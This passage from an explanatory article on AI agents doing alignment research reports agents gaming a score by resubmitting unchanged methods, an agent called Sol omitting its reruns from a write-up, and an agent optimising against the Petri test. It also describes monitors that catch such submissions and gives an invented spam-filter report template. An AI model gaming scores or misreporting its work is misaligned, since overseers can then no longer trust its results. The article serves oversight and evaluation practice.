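The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero after the researchers excluded those that damaged the model's other abilities. However, the people had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The audits and the hidden benchmark are better evidence that the methods work.

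The agents showed some of the same misbehavior as in Epoch's test. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. The signal and the agents' research ability were good enough for this task, and the monitor and later tests limited the harm from misleading submissions.

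In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

The success may not extend to problems without good measures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, whose results could look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. A held-out test can't find such an error if nobody knows how to measure it.

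### A one-page report

A company can guard against selective write-ups by requiring the same short report after every search. Software should fill in the counts and scores from the company's own log, because an agent may leave out its reruns, as Sol did. This is a report on an invented run:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edits tried | 310, of which the agent kept 14 |
| Training runs during the search | 335: the starting program, 310 edits and 24 repeats of unchanged programs |
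| Validation accuracy | 96.4% before, 98.5% after (the same 1,000 messages for every edit) |
| Test accuracy | 96.0% before, 97.1% after (1,000 messages, opened after the search) |
| Direct comparison on the test messages | The old and new filters differ on 17; the new one is right on 14 |
| Spread over seeds, test accuracy | Old program 95.8–96.2%, new program 96.7–97.3% (five retrainings of each) |
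| Score components, test messages | Spam let in: 34 before, 21 after. Genuine messages blocked: 6 before, 8 after |
| Inspection | Two programmers read the final code and found no stored answers |
| Reproduction | A colleague rebuilt the filter on another computer and got 97.0% |
| Trial in use | Two weeks beside the old filter. Staff read 200 messages on which the two disagreed; the new one was right on 138 |
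| Known omissions | The filter ignores attachments. The test mail comes from the same months as the training mail. There were too few invoices to compare |
| Status of the test set | Used. The next search needs new messages |

About half of the 2.1-point validation gain carried over to the test messages. Two equally good filters would split 17 disagreements at least this unevenly in only about one of 80 comparisons. The ranges across seeds also don't overlap, so the new program is very probably more accurate.

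The new filter may also block more genuine mail. The rise from 6 messages to 8 could easily be chance, but these mistakes harm the company most. Before it lets the new filter block anything, the company should run both filters on several hundred genuine invoices that neither has been trained or tested on.
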